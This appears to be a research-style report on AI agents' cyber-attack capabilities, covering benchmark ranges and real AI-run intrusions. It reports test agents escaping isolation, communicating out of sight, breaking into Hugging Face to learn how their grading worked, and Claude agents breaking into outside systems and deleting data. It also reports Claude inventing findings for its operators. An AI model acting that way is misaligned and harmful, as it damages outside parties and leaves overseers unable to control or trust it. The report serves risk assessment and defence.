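| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 85% |

The agent in the bottom row is no more likely than the agent in the top row to complete any single step on its first try, but it finishes more than four times as often.

Recovering from a mistake is harder than retrying a failed step. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a set of tests based on real incidents, lists some of the ways models lose track. They choose the wrong branch of a plan, continue into dead ends, or act on a false assumption about the network's state. An agent inside Harrow, for example, might treat the technician's expired password as current. Every later step that relies on the password will fail, and repeating those steps won't help until the agent reconsiders that assumption.

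To build a scenario, Irregular's analysts work out which decisions the attackers made in a real case and what each decision depended on. They then create a new network that requires similar decisions, sometimes with simulated employees whom the model has to deceive. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

According to Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on these scenarios, which require combining several steps, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. The two models were almost level on isolated network attack tasks, at 94% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had most of the separate skills already, but it often couldn't combine them into a whole attack.

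### AISI's study of seven models

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. The other simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery, and takes 7 steps.

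With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it with the same number of tokens, so the improvement didn't come only from using more tokens per attempt.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, but only about 6 for those 22 steps. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Counting steps overstates how close a model is to finishing when the longest work comes at the end.

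Models did much worse on the industrial range. The newest ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third. They were still the first models to complete any steps there reliably. The low scores are weak evidence about skill with industrial equipment, because an attacker has to get through ordinary office systems first. When AISI later tested Mythos Preview on its industrial range, Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the office part.

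### What more computation buys

The study also found that models completed more steps when they could use more tokens, and that the number of steps rose with the logarithm of the computation. In other words, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps:

average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

Here a is the average at 10 million tokens and b is the number of steps gained from ten times as many.

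Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the same model averaged 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens, a gain of about 6.2. This is close to the study's finding that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would raise 9.8 steps to 15.6.

| Tokens | Average steps for Opus 4.6 |
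|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 (measured) |
| 20 million | 11.7 (from the formula) |
| 50 million | 14.1 (from the formula) |
| 100 million | 16 (measured) |

Each doubling of the number of tokens adds about 1.9 steps, so the same gain takes 10 million more tokens when starting from 10 million, but 50 million more when starting from 50 million.

The attacker needs no extra skill to get this gain and only has to pay to run the agent for longer. A developer that tests a model with a small budget can therefore underestimate what a patient criminal would get from it.

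AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens, though the trend must end at some point, if only because the attack has just 32 steps. If it continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 930 million tokens to average 22 steps. Mythos Preview reached that average with at most 100 million, so on this range, switching to the newer model helped roughly as much as giving Opus 4.6 nine times as many tokens.

The token limit also affects AISI's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit, models would succeed so often that AISI could no longer estimate this length reliably. AISI's researchers warned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

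### The first complete attacks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, equalling the best single run in the earlier study, and took over the whole network in three attempts.

If every step were equally difficult, finishing 3 runs in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96% per step, and the unsuccessful runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The seven unsuccessful runs actually averaged about 18. Seven runs are few, but the difference suggests that a handful of difficult steps stopped the model and that it got through the easier ones more than 96% of the time. If so, a modest improvement at the difficult steps could greatly increase the number of complete attacks.

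OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve one of AISI's ranges from start to finish. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* covers this result and those of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Average steps of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | None |
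| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 (100 million tokens) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 (100 million tokens) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes may be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead about one time in five. The Cooling Tower results are stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version solved that range and the older one never had.

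The Last Ones was also an easy target because it had no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but that is still a concern for a firm like Harrow.

AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the best closed models than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that the narrower gap didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, judged that a small set of closed models were no longer the only ones able to carry out autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded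 it, so its results on a weakly defended range matter long after better models have surpassed them.

### AgentCyberRange

AISI built its ranges and ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't easily repeat them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an independent check. The researchers, from Fudan University in China, published their ranges and testing software in June so that others could run the same tests.

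The evaluation divides an attack into two parts. In the web part, an agent looks for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, as an attacker would when trying to get in from outside. In the network part, the agent starts with an entry point and tries to spread through eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total. The agent can't reach many of these machines until it has taken control of another, and some programs have no useful flaw. Separate software checks each reported success against what happened on the target.

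Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness. The best was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Part of the attack | Little information | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through the network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

In the web part, the hints could include the address of a vulnerable page and the type of flaw. They doubled the success rate, so finding the flaws was a large part of the difficulty. In the network part, the hints could include a map of the network and its known vulnerabilities. These hints helped proportionally less, and GPT-5.5 still failed more than half the tasks, so carrying out the attack was also difficult.

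Agents often missed hidden pages, gave different results when the researchers repeated a test, and failed at attacks with several dependent steps. They also found real vulnerabilities that the researchers hadn't included in the test, among them a zero-day in a popular program. A model can therefore find a vulnerability that experts didn't know about and still fail to turn it into a complete attack.

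These percentages are not directly comparable with AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Liu and colleagues counted successful tasks across many targets, while AISI counted complete attacks on one network. In both sets of results, a model could sometimes carry out a long attack, but far from reliably. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems they tested were not yet dependable attackers from end to end. That conclusion covers GPT-5.5 and the other five combinations, and AISI's tests of newer models later in the year had very different results.

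Publishing the ranges also creates a risk that future models will learn the solutions during training, and their high scores would then partly reflect memory. Irregular avoids this by keeping its scenarios private, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account of them.

### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

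In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find a way through that the builders hadn't intended. This is much closer to what a real attacker faces.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded without human help in every completed run.

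| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A fault in AISI's equipment, unrelated to the test, cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took almost three times as long. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

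Some news reports compared the five-hour run with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model took five hours to pass the test, while people took five months to build it. The two figures therefore don't compare human and AI attackers.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI said they carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. In Anthropic's 2025 work on simulated networks, models did better when given a specialised toolkit that turned their general decisions into exact commands, whereas the Astra models could make their own tools when needed.

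GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at the task, though AISI said it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. OpenAI released Sol in July. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later in September, succeeded in every completed run.

### How much did the conditions help?

Several features of the Zero Energy test made the attack easier than a real one, and a few made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect |
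|---|---|
| AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public versions |
| Automated security controls were running, but no security team watched or responded | Easier than a well-defended company |
| A set-up error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start | Easier than attacking from outside |
| The models had no login credentials | Harder than starting with a stolen password |
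| The models had no internet access | Harder, because they couldn't look things up or download tools |
| The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users | Mixed: less to search, but fewer ways to attack |

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards between 10 and 13 November, and says the results don't reflect performance with them on. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards or stole it than of what a criminal could do with OpenAI's public service with the safeguards in place. They also suggest what later open-weight models might do if they catch up.

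The absence of internet access followed an incident AISI reported in August, in which agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

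Because the set-up error gave the models extra access, they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The test therefore shows that they could get from a foothold to their goal, but not that they could have gained the foothold. The Last Ones also began after entry, so the error made the two ranges more alike than AISI had intended.

Most of the PaperCut intrusions stalled at this stage. An attacker using a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards might have taken over many more of the networks behind the 440 servers. However, real networks vary much more than simulated ones, and some of those organisations had people who could notice an intruder.

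Twelve successes in twelve runs are also limited evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve the same result about 5% of the time. More importantly, all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break through Zero Energy reliably, but not how many other networks it could break through. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, but can't quantify the difference.

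Even with these limits, the invented thief who values Harrow's data at $20,000 would break even on $168 attempts if one in 119 succeeded. Finding a way in, getting a model without safeguards and selling the data would all cost extra. But the work inside the network, which took skilled people days, would no longer make Harrow too expensive to attack.

Zero Energy also bears on whether a model with only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack from beginning to end, the part of the Critical threshold that OpenAI's own tests covered less well. One could reasonably object that a network with no security team isn't really hardened, and that a model with extra starting access hasn't carried out the whole attack, though OpenAI's rating doesn't rest on Zero Energy alone.

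AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test every time may be capable of much more. The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models finished it the first time AISI used it. AISI plans to test other developers' models on the range. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so testers can measure breaking in separately from moving around inside.

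## What have AI-run intrusions into real organisations shown?

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into companies and government bodies and worked inside them for hours or days with little direction. No public case yet shows an agent hiding in a network for months, as the SolarWinds intruders did. Intrusions into real organisations are harder to interpret than tests on AISI's simulated networks because nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. But they show what happens when victims can respond, whereas AISI's networks had no security staff watching them and no real data to lose.

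### GTG-1002, September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some at major technology companies and government agencies.

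The group had built a framework that used Claude to divide each attack into small technical jobs and pass them to other copies of Claude, which worked on several targets at once. The framework also kept a record of each intrusion, so Claude could resume the work days later without anyone explaining what had already happened. People still made the main decisions.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
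|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed hundreds of services | Almost nothing |
| Getting in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the attack |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

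Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and people divided the time. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it. If people spent less time on the shorter jobs, they accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the total time. At that rate, one operator could in theory supervise about 20 intrusions at once.

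Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign and people did the other 10–20%. If people had previously done all of it, the same staff could now run five to ten times as many intrusions.

Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

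The evidence also suggests that once Claude had collected the intelligence the group wanted, the group handed its persistent access to other teams. If the intrusions then continued for months, people rather than Claude may have carried them out.

### Doubts about the evidence

The security blog mbgsec (2025) accepted that AI had considerably improved the attackers' ability to coordinate tools, write exploits, move through networks and analyse data. But it criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical data, such as traces of the attack that other companies could look for in their own records. It also called the attack very noisy, and asked why Chinese spies who wanted to stay secret would use Claude when they had plenty of Chinese models.

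The missing data matters most because outsiders need it to check the figure of 80–90%. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. The framework sustained several operations per second at its peak, which is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands. But Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude. Any work it did by hand or with other software would be missing from the total, so the model's real share may have been lower.

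Anthropic concedes a good deal on novelty. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools that anyone can download, and that the new part was how the framework coordinated them. Anthropic also partly addressed the complaint about data in its September 2026 misuse report, where it lists technical traces for several of the groups it describes. It now calls the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than its original wording.

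Neither report explains why the group chose Claude. Perhaps Claude was better at the work than the Chinese models available in 2025, and the group cared more about results than about secrecy. Other companies have since found agents doing similar work, as in the PaperCut campaign. Their findings don't rely on Anthropic's records, which makes the basic account easier to believe.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

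Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations vary widely in how long the AI worked and how much people directed it.

| Group | Time | Independence of the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not given | People made each targeting decision, but some jobs ran unattended | More than 20 organisations targeted, email taken from at least eight |
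| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters | About 34 hours for one theft | Agents did nearly all the work | More than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 companies |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking and seeking money | About four days for one campaign | Agents tested and attacked targets without supervision in part of the operation | Attacks on about 30 AI companies |
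| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | A month | A framework managed agents that did reconnaissance and checked findings | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The hacktivist is the clearest example of what one person can now do with AI. This person broke into a third of the European political parties, media organisations and think tanks on a target list and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. The stolen material included party members' records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to the targeted political movement.

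The hacktivist's success rate of a third is higher than GTG-1002's handful out of 30, but it isn't evidence of greater skill, because a political party's website is usually a much easier target than a large technology company.

Another group, GTG-10007, used AI agents that worked most independently on research and document collection, where a mistake was least likely to alert a victim. The group's members spoke Chinese, and two were undergraduates. Their agents searched security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock, even while their owners were away, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule. People took a more direct part when the group was inside a victim's network.

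Attackers had also begun to deal with the false reports that troubled GTG-1002. GTG-50020 used a process that retested each of the agents' findings and kept only those that gave working access. A model can still invent a password, but the process discards it without a person having to test it.

GTG-50020 still failed at its main aim, which was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It broke into one AI vendor, stole the vendor's keys for several AI services and then attacked about 30 AI companies to try to get access to the model, but none of its more than a dozen approaches worked.

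Anthropic adds two cautions. People kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. How independently the AI acted is also a poor guide to harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

None of these operations used Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, so they probably understate what attackers could do with those models if the safeguards failed.

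### Four days in Taiwan's government networks

In August 2026, the Israeli AI company Dream described an intrusion in which a group of AI agents attacked an Asian government for four days. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

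Dream didn't name the country, but Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* says a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times it was Taiwan. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which is consistent with a target in Taiwan. Messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. That suggests who wrote them, but it can't show whether a state was behind the attack.

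Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that hackers abroad had used AI agents to attack its government in July. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry said it had determined the source but didn't disclose it. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident. Both this and Dream's account can be true, because an agency can remove an intruder after losing its records.

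The two accounts differ more on how independent the agents were. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. The ministry instead described "a hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents. Dream may have studied mainly the agents' part of the attack, while the ministry could also see what people did. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber similarly looked at different parts of the PaperCut campaign.

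If the ministry is right, the claim to be first is very weak, because GTG-1002 had already entered government agencies in 2025 with Claude doing most of the work. Trend Micro also tracks a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an AI agent helping from first access to lateral movement.

An AI agent was also used against a Thai ministry in the same month as the agents in Taiwan. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, an analysis by the security company Hunt.io, describes how the agent mapped the ministry's network by itself. Its operator had compromised several of the ministry's systems. Hunt.io saw the operation only because the attacker had left files publicly accessible on a server between 9 and 13 July.

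### Hugging Face: an intrusion that nobody ordered

The largest AI-run intrusion into a single company happened during a test, with no attacker behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face.

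OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the test start a shared message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own commands inside Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access, less than 13 hours later |
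| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were probably responsible |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. The agents spent the last two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

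Hugging Face believed that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had access to the agents' reasoning and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research.

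They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but believed the scoring system would check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

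As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they expected the results to help the other agents.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say that any removal that mattered to their conclusions is noted. Their account of the motive is still stronger than Hugging Face's, because they could read what the attacking agents wrote while planning.

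The agents' capabilities matter more than their goals for judging misuse risk. They found previously unknown flaws, gained administrator access and copied four private code repositories at a company with real defenders. A criminal using the same models without safeguards could have told them to take something more valuable. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, but this reflects their narrow goal more than any limit on their access.

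Some features of the incident would be hard for a criminal to copy. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which few gangs could afford. Its internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

Some security specialists thought the incident revealed more about OpenAI's precautions than about the danger from attackers. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls it more of a containment story and argues that ordinary security measures still decide the outcome. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns of inflated claims about such events. These specialists are right about the cause, since OpenAI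 failed to isolate its test and somebody had left working credentials in public. But criminals also look for exposed credentials, so the agents' success in using them is still evidence of what an attacker could do.

### Claude's four break-ins

The four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 were much smaller. They involved seven test runs, each with a single Claude agent working for 10 to 34 hours. As at OpenAI, no attacker directed the agents. The testers had set Claude capture-the-flag challenges, and Claude looked for the answers in other people's systems.

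A single agent could break into outside systems and copy or delete data. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 outside systems, and the model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

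Anthropic found no sign that the agents had coordinated or tried to hide what they had done. These runs show that breaking into a real organisation doesn't take hundreds of cooperating agents. Nobody had asked Claude to avoid detection, so it's unclear from these runs whether it could have.

Later tests suggest that a model's ability to attack and its willingness to do so can change independently. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate may mean that such accidents will become rarer, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal will try to persuade the model that the attack is legitimate.

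### Has an AI-run intrusion stayed hidden for long?

Spies often need to stay in a network unnoticed for months, which is different from taking it over in a weekend. No publicly reported AI-run intrusion has lasted nearly as long as the SolarWinds intrusion.

| Case | Reported duration | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 2½ days | Time inside one company |
| Taiwan | 4 days | The operation Dream described |
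| Mexico | 9 days | Compromise of six government bodies |
| GTG-50029 | A month | A campaign against 42 targets |
| SolarWinds | 6 to 9 months | Time in which the back door stayed open in some networks |

The hacktivist spread the month-long campaign over many victims, and Anthropic doesn't say how long any one intrusion lasted, so even this campaign isn't an example of an intruder staying hidden in one network for a long time.

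The case of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 comes closest to showing a long-running AI-enabled intrusion. Anthropic links the group to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds hack. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, and rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. AI therefore did some of the work of staying hidden, directed by people who were already good at it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the group remained in any network, so the case doesn't show a presence that lasted for months.

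Google says current agent frameworks trade stealth for speed. An agent that doesn't know a network learns by trying things, and each attempt might alert a defender. Suppose every action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm that somebody investigates. A careful intruder who takes 200 actions has about an 82% chance of setting off none. An attack with 17,600 actions, as at Hugging Face, would set off about 18 on average and almost certainly at least one. Real alarms aren't independent, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

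Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Anthropic says GTG-1002 was also eventually detected because its attack was sustained.

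An intrusion can continue despite visible signs if nobody understands them. From May, agents left messages for one another on OpenAI's internal systems. On 26 May, one of the company's teams saw some of this activity and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

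OpenAI removed the compromised server on 5 July, but agents found another way to communicate within days. On 19 July, agents in a different test found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. These events spanned almost ten weeks, but they came from separate test runs with a clean-up in between, not one continuous intrusion. They show that access can outlast the agents that first obtained it, so a defender who removes one agent may still leave behind everything another needs to get in.

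The lack of reported quiet cases is weak evidence that there are none. If there were 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders discovered 60% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones, the public record would contain 60 noisy cases and 5 quiet ones. A reader would conclude that AI-run intrusions are nearly always noisy, although half of them were quiet.

How these cases were discovered makes the distortion worse. Hunt.io relied on an attacker's carelessness, and Anthropic can see an operation only if the attacker uses Claude. Both would miss a disciplined group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Anthropic had complete records of its own tests, and the agent behind the January break-in made no attempt to hide. Even so, Anthropic's first search missed the break-in, and the company learned of it only in August.

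Some AI-run intrusions may also be too recent to have been discovered. Agents have been able to do this kind of work for only a year or two, and the SolarWinds campaign went undiscovered for more than a year. An AI-run intrusion that began in January 2026 and stayed hidden for as long would still be undiscovered.

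## Do these abilities hold up against well-defended targets?

A "well-defended" target may be hardened, monitored, or actively defended by people. The best models can now break some hardened software and at least one hardened simulated network, but there is much less evidence that they can do so unnoticed or while someone is trying to stop them.

A hardened target is patched and well configured, so it has few weaknesses to exploit. Harrow Freight would harden its network by updating its old login server. A monitored target has software that raises an alarm when something suspicious happens, such as the technician's account logging in at three in the morning. An actively defended target also has people who investigate the alarm and remove the intruder, in this case by ringing the technician and disabling the account.

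| Test | Hardened? | Monitored? | Actively defended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones | No | AISI counted alerts, but they didn't affect the score | No |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Yes | Automated security controls, with nobody watching | No |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Yes, to varying degrees | Not part of the test | No |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra | Yes | Not part of the test | No |

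AISI had installed monitoring software on its earlier ranges but hadn't set it to block anything, according to an AISI account quoted by a commenter on dgavey's forum thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also noted that a model that sets off many alerts may be less of a threat, even if it completes more steps. The reporter Tom Quinn wrote that, after the April tests, AISI couldn't determine whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI has since answered this question for one hardened network with its Zero Energy results, but not for a network that people are defending.

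### Real systems, fixed conditions

Tests of hacking ability often use flaws that the testers planted or that are already published. The solution to a published flaw may be in a model's training data. Testers can avoid this by letting models look for new flaws in software of their choice, but then the testers can't repeat the test or compare models fairly.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which models attack real systems, such as phones, databases and online services, that keep their normal protections where possible. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. Each challenge sets a goal, such as retrieving a certain file, and fixes the model's tools, starting access and time or token limit. To succeed, the model has to produce evidence that it reached the goal, usually a hidden value. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known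 flaw, so not every success involves a zero-day.

Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to estimate how difficult each challenge is from factors such as how closely other researchers have examined the software and how strong its protections are. It also looks for partial success. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to detect which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with an unusual name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches its goal.

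In September 2026, Irregular published these results for GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty predictions don't seem very accurate. Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. The Elite challenges are probably harder, because a model with a 39% chance of solving each would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. But seven is a small sample, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail them all about 6% of the time.

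Irregular doesn't define the "fully hardened targets" that Astra failed to break, or say whether they are the Elite challenges. If they are, the conclusion that Astra can't break such targets is based on only seven challenges.

Irregular also warns that results are comparable only if testers run the models on the same version of the benchmark at the same time, because patches and newly published flaws change how hard the challenges are. It used the same version for Astra and Sol but doesn't say when it tested each. This casts only slight doubt on the comparison, because Astra solved more than twice as many challenges.

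### Evasion scores

FrontierCyber doesn't yet measure whether a model can avoid detection, though Irregular may add challenges in which the model must reach its goal without triggering alarms. The most direct evidence on evasion comes from Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a separate set of 22 well-defined tasks.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
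| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra reached the maximum score on both kinds of attack task but barely improved on evasion, where it had plenty of room to do so. The pattern was reversed in early 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of Google DeepMind's challenges on staying hidden but only 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The two companies used different models and challenges, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but models' ability to attack seems to have grown much faster than their ability to hide.

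Irregular doesn't explain why evasion lagged. Perhaps models get clearer feedback on attacks, because they can see whether an exploit worked but not whether they have set off an alarm.

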